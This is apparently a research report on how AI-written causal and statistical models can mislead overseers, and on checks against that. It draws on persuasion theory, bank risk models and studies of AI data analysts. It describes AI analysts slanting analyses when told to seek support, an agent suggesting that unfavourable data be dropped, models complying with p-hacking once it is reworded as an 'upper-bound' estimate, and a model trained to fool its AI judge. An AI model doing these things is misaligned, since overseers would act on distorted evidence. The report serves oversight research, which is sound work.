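The rule about the bridge could survive because the operator never opens the gate at high water. A model can also match every record the operator does collect and still lead to the wrong decision.

### Two graphs that fit equally well

Suppose the operator's log covers 100 storms and notes whether debris had piled up at the gate and whether the gate jammed.

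| | Jam | No jam |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | 16 | 4 |
| No debris | 4 | 76 |

Debris might jam the gate, or a jammed gate might collect debris. Here is a program for each theory:

```
# debris → jam
debris ~ YesNo(0.20)
jam    ~ YesNo(0.80 if debris, else 0.05)

# jam → debris
jam    ~ YesNo(0.20)
debris ~ YesNo(0.80 if jam, else 0.05)
```

Both programs assign probabilities of 16%, 4%, 4% and 76% to the four combinations, so they will get the same score on this log and on any later log kept in the same way.

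The two programs give different answers about whether the operator should buy a steel screen to keep debris away. To predict the effect of an action, we remove the arrows pointing into the variable the action controls and set that variable by hand. In the first program, setting debris to "no" lowers the jam rate from 20% to 5%. In the second, the jam rate stays at 20%, so the screen would waste money.

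Two models are *observationally equivalent* if no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two causal graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two causes that aren't themselves joined. The chain storm → power cut → jam has no collider, so reversing both arrows gives an equivalent graph. In debris → jam ← power cut, the jam is a collider, and observers can detect this from the data. Debris and power cuts may be unrelated overall, but they are related among storms in which the gate jammed, because a jam with the power on was probably due to debris.

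*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that even with infinite data, no statistical test can pick one causal graph from a set of equivalent ones. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain that this matters more for decisions than for forecasts, because any of the equivalent graphs can predict what an observer will see, but only the true graph can predict the effect of every possible action.

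*Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes two ways to narrow the choice. One is to assume something about the form of the relationships, but an author with a stake in the answer could choose a convenient assumption. The other is to experiment. The operator could toss a coin before each storm and clear away the debris if it lands heads. If jams are rarer after heads, debris causes jams. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) states that, in general, intervening on one variable reveals the direction of every arrow that touches it.

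*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. For 32 variables that is 6 experiments, compared with 31 if the experimenter randomises one variable at a time. The result assumes no hidden variables or feedback loops. It also requires variables that can be randomised, and a reservoir operator can't randomise storms.

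### When only one graph fits

An overseer who can't experiment could still be strict and accept an arrow only if every graph that fits the data contains it. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies how well this works. In its model, an author who knows the true graph decides which variables to show. The overseer then sees how those variables are statistically related, with no sampling error.

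Under this rule, if jams cause debris, no selection of variables can convince a strict overseer that debris causes jams. A more trusting overseer, who accepts any graph that fits, would believe whichever direction the author proposed.

But the author can still pass off a hidden common cause as a direct effect. Burkovskaya and Starkov imagine a business school whose degree does nothing for earnings. Able and sociable people are more likely to take the degree, and they also earn more. The school publishes data on degrees, earnings and job experience. Experience raises earnings and has nothing to do with who takes the degree. Degrees and experience are therefore unrelated overall but related among people with the same earnings, which is the trace of a collider. With only these three variables, the one graph that fits is

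```
degree → earnings ← experience
```

The school has published only true figures, and the strict overseer concludes that the degree raises earnings.

This mistake is much harder to correct than to cause. Even if an employer reveals the data on ability, equally able people's degrees and earnings will still be correlated, because social skills affect both. The employer has to reveal every common cause of degrees and earnings before the arrow disappears, whereas the school needed only one extra variable to cause the mistake.

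The strict overseer mistakenly considers only graphs of the listed variables. A graph with an unlisted common cause of degrees and earnings fits the school's data just as well, and in this case it is correct. Overseers who allow for unlisted causes would accept far fewer arrows, but they would not accept the one between degrees and earnings.

### The best-fitting story wins

So far the overseer has had unlimited data. A short record gives the author more room, because some of what it contains is chance.

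*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) considers an overseer who can judge models but can't invent them. The overseer starts with a belief about some fact and a model of how the record came about. The author reads the record and proposes another model. The overseer adopts whichever model gives the record the higher probability and uses it to update the belief. The author can't alter the record or the starting belief.

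Suppose a contractor wants the operator to believe that the gate's old grease caused its jams. The grease has since been replaced, so the operator would feel safe raising the water level. The operator gives this theory a probability of 10%, and assumes that the gate jams in 20% of storms regardless of which grease is used. The gate jammed in the only storm so far. The operator's model assigns that record a probability of 0.2, and the contractor's model must assign it at least as much.

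The boldest claim would be that the gate jams if the old grease was bad and never otherwise. A jam would then prove the theory. But this model gives a jam a probability of only 0.1, so the operator rejects it. The contractor has to concede that the gate sometimes jams with good grease too:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20

This model ties with the operator's, and we assume the author wins ties. The operator's belief in the grease theory rises to 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%.

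The contractor can't do any better than that. By Bayes' rule,

new belief = μ₀ × P(record | theory) / P(record)

where μ₀ is the starting belief. P(record | theory) is at most 1, and P(record) must be at least the fit of the operator's own model, F. So

new belief ≤ μ₀ / F

A model that makes the data unsurprising can't change the overseer's beliefs much. This limits how far the model's author can mislead the overseer, since a model that would change those beliefs a lot usually fits too badly to be accepted. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the author can lead the overseer to any belief within this limit if the overseer is willing to consider every possible model.

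Unfortunately F shrinks as the record grows, because any particular sequence of events becomes improbable.

| Record | Probability under the operator's model | Highest belief the contractor can produce |
|---|---|---|
| One storm, no jam | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| One storm, one jam | 0.2 | 50% |
| Four storms, one jam | 0.10 | 98% |
| Ten storms, two jams | 0.007 | No limit |

After ten storms, the contractor can propose a model in which bad grease was certain to fail in the third and seventh storms and no others, and good grease would have produced a different record. The probability of the actual record under this model is 0.1, about 15 times its probability under the operator's model. If the operator accepts the contractor's model, he will be certain that the grease was to blame.

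More data can therefore make an overseer easier to mislead if the data are open to interpretation. Data with only one plausible reading make the overseer harder to mislead. A laboratory analysis of the old grease would protect the operator better than data from another ten storms.

### Why the true model can lose

The operator could have exactly the right model and still lose this contest. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In fact, each company had the same chance of success. An investor who uses this true model, and initially considers every possible chance of success equally likely, forecasts a 57% chance that the next company will succeed. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count.

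| Model | Probability of the record | Forecast for the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance throughout (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| New chance after the second failure | 8.3% | 80% |

If the investor would consider any model at all, the persuader could push the forecast to 99%.

A true model of a noisy process must spread its probability over all the records that chance could have produced. An author who has already read the record can write a valid model that concentrates its probability on that record, such as the program that memorised the gate's three results.

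The overseer's mistake is to treat a model written after the data came in like one written before. The contractor could have tailored a story to any of the 1,024 possible ten-storm records. Suppose the operator treats all these stories together as one rival model, splits that model's weight equally among them, and averages over the models instead of picking one. Belief in the grease theory then rises only from 10% to about 11%. Bengio's suggested prior, which halves with every extra bit, has much the same effect, since it takes ten bits to record which of ten storms had jams.

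Averaging without this discount helps much less. If the operator gives the contractor's story the same initial weight as their own model, the average after ten storms is 94%. In the one-storm case, averaging even gives weight to the bold claim that an operator who picks the best fit would reject, which raises the belief to 40%.

Another remedy is to make authors commit to their models before the data arrive. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that this can fail if an author may offer several models. Suppose a voter thinks a politician has a 60% chance of being the rightful winner of an election. Before the vote, the politician tells the voter two stories. In one, the count is honest, and in the other, officials always announce the wrong winner.

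| Announcement | Probability if the count is honest | Probability if officials lie | What the voter concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The politician won | 60% | 40% | The count was honest, so the politician won |
| The politician lost | 40% | 60% | Officials lied, so the politician won |

The voter becomes certain of the same thing either way. A single model couldn't do this, because the beliefs it could produce must average out to the voter's starting belief. An overseer who asks for models in advance should therefore accept only one from each author.

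### Rival authors

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, inviting a second author to expose the first tends to make the data useless. Suppose one author wants the operator to believe the grease is at fault and another wants the operator to believe it isn't. Either can propose a model in which the record was certain to occur whether or not the grease was at fault. That model has a fit of 1, so no rival can fit better, and the limit μ₀ / F becomes μ₀. Whichever author is losing has a reason to propose it. The only stable result is that the operator returns to the starting belief of 10%, as if there had been no record.

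Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to trials. If jurors will consider any reading of the evidence, then after hearing skilled lawyers on both sides they reach the same verdict they would have reached without the evidence. Evidence that can be read only one way still affects the verdict. If jurors will consider only some readings, competition between the lawyers weakens the effect of the remaining evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

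When competing models are judged by how well they fit past data, even a well-meaning author can have a reason to propose a false one. In the entrepreneur example, a rival who proposes the true model can't stop the persuader from reaching 99%. A rival who wants the investor to end up with the correct forecast does better with a false model that gives the same forecast as the true one but fits the past 29 times as well, which holds the persuader to 76%.

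The two competing forecasters that Hudson proposes have better incentives because neither has seen the result when it forecasts. An overseer who sets AI authors against each other should likewise score them on events none of them has seen.

### False correlations from correct estimates

An author can also mislead by choosing what to measure. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021), in *Cheating with Models*, ask how strong a correlation an analyst can invent without altering the data. The analyst picks some variables, joins them in a causal graph and estimates each link correctly from an unlimited sample. The audience checks only that the model gets each variable's own distribution right.

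Suppose a company wants to show that a drug prolongs life, but survival takes ten years to measure. The company can quickly measure how the dose affects a marker in the blood, and old records show how that marker is related to survival. It proposes the graph

```
dose → marker → survival
```

With linear relationships, the model's correlation between dose and survival is the product of the correlations along the two links.

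Now suppose the drug does nothing for survival, so the true correlation is zero. The company can look for a marker that is correlated with both the dose and survival, but there is a limit. Since dose and survival are unrelated, the shares of the marker's variation that they account for can't add up to more than 100%. These shares are the squares of the correlations, so

(dose–marker correlation)² + (marker–survival correlation)² ≤ 1

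The product reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each correlation is about 0.71, so a useless drug can appear to have a correlation of 0.5 with survival.

Longer chains allow larger errors. For n variables and a true correlation of r, Eliaz and colleagues prove that the largest correlation the model can report is

(cos(arccos r / (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

We can picture a correlation as the cosine of an angle. Two unrelated variables are 90° apart, and the best marker lies halfway between them, at 45° from each. Two markers divide the 90° into three steps of 30°. The cosine of 30° is about 0.87, and its cube is about 0.65.

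| Variables in the chain | Largest false correlation when the true one is zero |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.73 |

As the chain grows, the limit approaches 1 for any true correlation above −1. With five variables, a true correlation of −0.5 can already appear as +0.56.

Reaching these limits takes exactly the right markers, but a large database may contain something close. Eliaz and colleagues searched World Health Organization data on countries' health and economies. In the data, the correlation between urban population and deaths from liver cancer was 0.05. A model that linked the two through coal consumption gave a correlation of 0.43, and the formula allows at most 0.525. The link sounds plausible, since cities might burn more coal and coal smoke might cause cancer. In a longer version of the paper, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), the false correlation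 was modest when the analyst could choose from ten variables and close to 0.5 with hundreds.

The size of the error depends on the kind of model. If every variable is a yes or no with even odds, a chain of any length can make a true correlation of zero look like at most about 0.37. If the audience doesn't check the individual distributions, a single regression with a badly chosen control variable can give a value as high as 0.71.

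### Which checks help

| Check | Reversed arrow | Hidden common cause | Story fitted to the record | False chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the independences the graph implies | No | Only if the cause is in the data | No | Yes, with data on both ends |
| Let the overseer choose the variables | No | If the overseer thinks of the cause | No | Largely |
| Score the model on data its author hasn't seen | No | No | Yes, with enough data | Yes, with data on both ends |
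| Run an experiment | Yes | Yes | If it tests the claim | Yes |

The coal model fails the first check badly. Its graph implies that urban population and liver cancer are unrelated among countries that burn the same amount of coal. An overseer with the same database could test that, or calculate the 0.05 directly. In the most misleading three-variable chain, the two ends are perfectly negatively correlated once the middle variable is fixed, so the failure would be hard to miss. The drug company's audience can't check its model this way, because nobody has yet measured survival in the people who took the drug.

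The choice of variables can mislead even when software chooses the graph. Eliaz and colleagues show that if the analyst picks the most misleading variables, a standard algorithm will connect them into the misleading chain on its own. An overseer who uses such an algorithm to check an AI author's arrows should therefore also ask why the data include these variables and not others.

Holding back data is the best general defence against explanations fitted to past data, but it can take a long time. The management book *Good to Great* picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and explained what had made them special. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that "these companies changed" fitted the returns up to then eight times as well as "nothing changed", but fitted 25% worse once they added nearly 20 more years. By then the book's author had published another book, about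 how great companies fall. An author who is allowed to revise the explanation whenever new data arrive can keep it fitting, so the overseer has to score the original version.

The operator has the same difficulty with the grease. If the contractor is right, the gate shouldn't jam again. But even if the gate still jams in 20% of storms, there is a 33% chance that the next five will pass without a jam.

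### How realistic are these overseers?

The rule of adopting the best-fitting model describes many people fairly well. In the experiments in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), the most common way of updating beliefs was to give full weight to the model that fitted best. Ambuehl and colleagues also report a laboratory test by Barron and Fries in which an adviser's interpretations changed people's predictions even when those people knew the adviser's incentives.

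People may be less naive when they act. Ambuehl and Thysen found that most people who can't tell which model is right choose cautiously, based on the worst outcomes. A cautious operator might listen to the contractor's story and still keep the water low.

The assumption that overseers can't come up with models themselves is reasonable for a juror or a small investor, but much less so for a regulator with statisticians or anyone who can ask a second AI system for alternatives. The strict overseer of Burkovskaya and Starkov is unrealistically well informed, since real overseers never see exact distributions. The audience in *Cheating with Models* checks each variable on its own but never checks correlations, which would be careless whenever the data are available.

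Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider overseers who demand a better fit from authors with a known bias. These overseers can still be misled, and they respond less to all data, including data that should change their minds.

An AI system, like the people who devised the theories, knows the data thoroughly and can search freely for a convenient model. A human analyst might try a few dozen markers, while an AI system could try every variable in the database and thousands of graphs. The overseer can discount for that search only if they know how large it was, so a submitted model should come with a log of every model the AI tried, kept by software that the AI can't edit.

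## What people and AI systems do when they have a stake in the conclusion

In theory, an author could badly mislead an overseer without altering any data. Evidence on whether authors do this, and whether overseers notice, comes from paid advisers in laboratory experiments, banks that write their own risk models, and AI systems that analyse data.

### Advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment framed as financial advice. An adviser and an investor both see whether a company succeeded or failed in each of ten years. The company changed its chief executive once in that time, and its chance of success depends on who is in charge. The investor has to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sends the investor an account made up of three numbers: the year of the change and the chances of success before and after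 it.

Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, some if the investor became pessimistic, and some if the investor's estimate was accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

In an example from the paper, the true chance of success is 66% for six years and 50% afterwards. An adviser paid to encourage optimism might put the change after year three and claim that the chance rose from 33% to 72%. Take this invented record, with S for success and F for failure:

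F S F S S S F S S F

| Account | Old chief executive | Current chief executive | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 66% for six years | 50% for four years | 0.14% |
| Adviser's | 33% for three years | 72% for seven years | 0.22% |

The false account fits about 1.6 times as well as the true one, because it credits three good years to the wrong person.

Barron and Fries found that advisers biased their claim about the current chief executive, then adjusted the other two numbers to fit the record. Investors' beliefs moved towards the advisers' claims, and moved further when the account fitted the record better. This happened even when the adviser had seen only the public record and the investor knew that.

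In one part of the experiment, investors saw the true process beside an adviser's account and had to choose the one closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's account 49% of the time, so they did about as well as if they had guessed.

Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors by telling them the adviser's incentives, by nudging them, and by giving them private information. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. An overseer may therefore gain little from knowing exactly how an AI author earned its reward.

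Competition worked better. Advisers who had to compete with a well-fitting account made their own accounts fit better and biased their claims less. But an overseer would have to find a good rival account. The investors had only ten data points and could not collect more, so the experiment shows what happens when overseers can judge a model only by its fit.

### Experts who work with an AI agent

Professional analysts with the data in front of them might be harder to sway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference. Each specialist analysed a data set with an AI agent and recommended whether to extend or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). For each of four analytical decisions and the recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two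 defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%.

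Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself. More worryingly, the specialists' explanations often hid the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A reviewer's signed explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer judged an AI-written model independently.

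### Banks that write their own risk models

Banks have had a strong reason to slant their models for about two decades. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, to absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which German banks adopted from 2007, a bank may use its own model of default risk to calculate how much capital it needs, if the regulator approves the model. A lower estimate of risk lets the bank hold less capital.

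In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied loans in Germany. Banks moved loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank often had some loans under its own model and others under fixed rules. An early version of the paper found that the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2% of borrowers default, a bank with that bias would report between 1% and 1.5%. Banks that stood to gain more from underreporting underreported more.

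The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated. This suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of the models they showed the regulator. In this report's terms, the models were not candid. The interest rates exposed the omission, just as an AI system's own forecasts could expose a gap in the program it wrote.

Several banks often lend jointly to one company, and each estimates the chance that it will default. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* and found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates for the same borrower. A regulator can make this comparison without waiting for anyone to default, but it won't reveal a bias that all the banks share.

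Banks also model their trading risk. Each bank states a daily loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred, and regulators count the days when its losses are larger. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng) found that banks exceeded their stated losses more often after their own capital had fallen. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate models.

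The regulators' test gives banks some room to understate risk. Under the traditional rule, a bank faces no extra charge if its losses exceed the model's limit on at most four of 250 trading days. If the days are independent, an accurate model, with losses above the limit on 1% of days, passes about 89% of the time. A model that understates risk enough to double that rate still passes about 44% of the time.

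In 2017 international regulators agreed on an *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The requirement is based on *risk-weighted assets*, which count riskier loans more heavily. The total a bank uses can't be less than 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. Suppose the formula gives €80 billion and the bank's models give €40 billion. The bank has to use €58 billion, so a basic 8% capital requirement rises from €3.2 billion to €4.64 billion. The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025 and is set to rise in steps to 72.5% in 2030.

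A reservoir operator could similarly set a floor. If the simple historical jam rate is 20%, the operator could refuse to plan with any rate below 14.5%, whatever the AI's model implies. This would keep a slanted estimate of 5% out of the plan without anyone having to prove that it was slanted. It would also waste water if the gate's jam rate really had fallen to 5%.

### AI analysts told what to find

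In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI systems three questions that researchers had already studied. One was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, another was whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and the third was about television news and political views. Each AI analyst received the data, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. It chose its own methods and reported whether the data supported the hypothesis.

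The researchers used four language models and five sets of instructions. Another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and checked it for methodological problems. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed.

| Instructions to the analyst | Share the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
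| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| The same, more forcefully, without mentioning it in the report | 57% |

Between the first and last sets of instructions, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming question. Removing the rejected runs narrowed these differences but didn't eliminate them. An expectation that the hypothesis was true or false had only a modest effect without an instruction to look for support.

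In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that instructing one agent to seek supporting findings raised its rate of favourable verdicts from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. An overseer can guard against this by ignoring the author's summary and either looking at the estimates or running the model.

AI systems refuse some requests to slant an analysis. According to *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, Asher and colleagues found in 640 sessions that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex refused to produce significant results when asked outright, but complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate. A refusal therefore shows that the AI recognised the request as one to slant the analysis, and that recognition may depend on the wording.

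*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) provides some evidence from the ordinary use of an AI agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. Many of the staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as dropping the data from unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for such suggestions.

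### When a belief is enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts opposing beliefs but told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The study covered four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each analyst fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

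Forty-two teams of human researchers had already analysed the same immigration data to estimate how welfare support would change with each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. The estimates from teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The AI analysts with opposing beliefs differed by 2.0 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the AI analysts still differed by 0.8 points.

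The logs show that the two groups got almost the same results in the first round. The gap then grew with each round as they tried different kinds of analysis. For example, analysts who favoured immigration more often measured new arrivals, which tended to give positive results. Analysts who opposed it more often counted all the immigrants living in a country, which tended to give negative results. At the end, each group also picked results that suited its belief.

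One analyst with an anti-immigration belief took a simple negative association as evidence. Another, with a pro-immigration belief, saw nearly the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them. Either response can be reasonable, but each analyst scrutinised only the results it didn't like.

Beliefs mattered a lot in Miao's experiment but little in the study by Bertran and colleagues. The length of the search probably explains the difference, since the gap in Miao's experiment was near zero until the analysts had seen some results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, also report that subtle wording can push agents to search for a confirming analysis.

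Newer AI systems may be less affected by having a stake in the conclusion. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), an agent with a pro-immigration prompt ran the same regression on six measures of welfare attitudes. All six estimates were negative, and the agent reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which went against the view it was prompted to favour. Of 20 runs with an anti-immigration prompt, 11 arrived at the same analysis. But the agents still tended to try several analyses and prefer the statistically significant ones, so they could exaggerate a result without favouring either side.

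### Instructions are not rewards

None of these studies trained an AI analyst with a reward for reaching a particular conclusion. The researchers changed the instructions but not the language model. We therefore can't infer from their figures how biased an AI author would become if training rewarded it whenever the operator agreed to raise the water level.

Training could be worse than instructions in at least two ways. First, Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the code and data, so that readers can see what someone asked the AI to do, but a tendency acquired in training would not appear in those instructions. Second, training could teach the author how to get past the auditor. In the table above, the auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most forceful instructions, but none of those analysts had learned from earlier rejections. If training rewarded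 the 43% that passed, the author would produce more analyses like them. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to fool its AI judge in much this way.

However, the most forceful instructions told the analyst to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means, and few developers would choose a reward that crude. An AI rewarded for predicting new data would have some reason to resist a false conclusion, although rewarding fit to data has its own problems, such as likelihood hacking.

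In one respect, the banks are a closer match for an optimized AI author than the AI analysts are, because the banks gained from what their models led the regulator to accept. But banks are groups of people who understand the rules and can plan around them, and an AI author may respond to a reward differently. Until someone trains AI authors under both kinds of reward and compares their models, the best estimate of the danger has to combine evidence from people who had a real stake with evidence from AI systems that didn't.

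### What an auditor can catch

AI auditors have become very good at finding errors in statistical papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) built a benchmark to measure the share of research errors that different AI systems detect. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026 the best systems found five errors in six, and in July 2026 one system, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99% when tested on one error at a time. The cost of detecting half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

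These auditors should catch a wrong formula or an unsuitable method in an AI-written model, but an analysis can be slanted without containing an error. In Miao's experiment, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and the pass rate was similar for analysts with opposing beliefs. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of the reports without knowing that an AI had written them, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31. An auditor that found every error would therefore not have removed most of the disagreement.

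Miao's reviewers saw a summary of each final analysis. The auditor in Bertran's study saw a log of the whole search, and it rejected over half of the analyses from analysts who were looking for support. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Miao's analysts weren't told to seek a particular result. Still, a reviewer needs the log to know how many other analyses an analyst tried and discarded.

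### Comparing one analysis with many

The overseer can also have many AI systems analyse the same data and see whether the submitted result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the *m-value*:

m = 2 × (share of analyses at least as extreme, in the same direction)

Suppose an author reports that a new grease cuts jams by 15 percentage points. The operator collects 1,000 other analyses of the maintenance log, none with major errors, and only 15 of them report a cut at least that large. The m-value is 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. If the author had picked an analysis at random, the m-value would be 0.05 or less 5% of the time.

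The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, unlike the familiar p-value, which is based on how the result might vary with new data under a fixed analysis.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data for about $100 and compared the human teams' results with them. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. For this question, the choice of analysis also created more uncertainty than chance variation in the data did. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval.

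That takes little enough effort for an overseer to do routinely, but it can't settle who is right. A result may be unusual because its author went looking for it, or because its author noticed a problem that everyone else missed. If the gate log omits every storm in which the power failed, 1,000 analyses of the log will share the error, and an analysis that corrects it will look extreme.

AI systems may also be too similar to count as independent. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI systems repeat a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about 720 million financial trades. The AI systems chose from a much narrower range of methods. For example, many people removed outliers or the periods around the market's opening and closing, but the AI systems rarely did. The AI estimates varied less than the human ones, and on the more complicated questions they also centred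 on different values.

Huang and colleagues don't assume that the humans were right wherever humans and AI differed, but their results mean that a thousand runs of one AI system count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Switching models didn't help much, since four OpenAI models made similar choices. Miao and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When they rebuilt their collection with another company's AI system, the two versions agreed on 93% of the judgments about which human results were extreme. This could mean that both versions reflect the data well, or that both systems tend to make the same choices. About 80% of the human analyses used methods that also appeared in the AI collection. That is some reason for confidence, but a careful overseer would still want a few analyses by people.

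### Choosing the analysis before the data arrive

Scientists often publish their analysis plan before they collect data, a practice called *preregistration*. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tests a version of this for AI analysts. Eleven language models each analyzed data from 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was false. The models tried statistical programs over ten rounds, saw the results, and then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

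| Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|
| Search on the complete data | 9.6–12.5% |
| Fix each program before its batch of data arrives | 5.4–7.9% |
| Take the second group's programs, reanalyse the complete data, report the most significant | 8.8–12.1% |

The intended false positive rate is 5%. Ten fully independent attempts would have raised it to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The actual increase was much smaller, presumably because different analyses of the same data tend to agree. The last row shows that the order of events provided the protection, because the same programs gave too many false positives once someone could choose among them after seeing all the data.

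This supports making an author commit to one version of a model before new data arrive. When waiting isn't practical, the overseer can hold back some of the existing data instead. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combined a test on held-back data with a complete log of the search, and found forecasting methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks.

Using old data carries an extra risk with AI systems because they may have read about the results in training. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts recalled the published findings about football referees instead of analysing the data. Data that didn't exist when the AI finished training are safer.

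### Searching for refutations

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI systems should spend their effort trying to refute a claim. To show why, they gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no relationship. Both agents succeeded using defensible methods.

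The results conflict less than they seem to. Here they are in the same units, as the change in a depression score for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood:

| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second agent chose an analysis too imprecise to detect the relationship, and its interval contains the first agent's estimate, so it didn't refute the relationship. The two verdicts appear to contradict each other, but the intervals are compatible with a small effect. An AI assigned to refute a world model could also choose an imprecise test, so the overseer should check whether the test was precise enough to detect the claimed effect.

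Fa and Culjak cite the POPPER system as evidence that automated refutation is practical. POPPER designs a series of tests that a hypothesis should pass if it is true, and combines their results to limit the rate of false positives. In a comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians did, in a fraction of the time.

POPPER tests hypotheses only against existing databases. It can't run the new experiments an overseer may need most, such as one to show whether debris jams the gate or a jammed gate collects debris.

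## Can testing show that a model is right where it matters?

Games are a good place to test written world models, because researchers have the true rules and can play as often as they like. Results so far are encouraging. Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games, four of them newly invented, and records of five random play-throughs of each. Gemini used these to write a simulator for each game, and a planning program ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Across 100 matches per game, the planner beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a planner that had the true code.

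Gemini was sometimes so easy to beat that a win didn't show the simulator was accurate. The gin rummy simulator passed only about 80% of its tests even after 500 calls to the language model, but the planner still won because Gemini played so badly. A perfect test score could also mislead. In one version of a bargaining game, the language model wrote code to infer what the other player held without ever seeing the hidden information. The code passed every test it was written against, but only 67% of new ones.

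Rodionov used a harder task, the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which come without instructions. In May 2026, a coding agent using GPT-5.5 fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58% on a scale that compares the number of actions with a human's. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41%. The agent tries out each plan in its own simulator. A helper program then carries out the plan in the real game and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction, so each plan also tests the simulator. These were single runs, and scores on the same game varied a lot between runs. Rodionov suspects that some failures began when the agent settled on a wrong simulator early and kept refining it.

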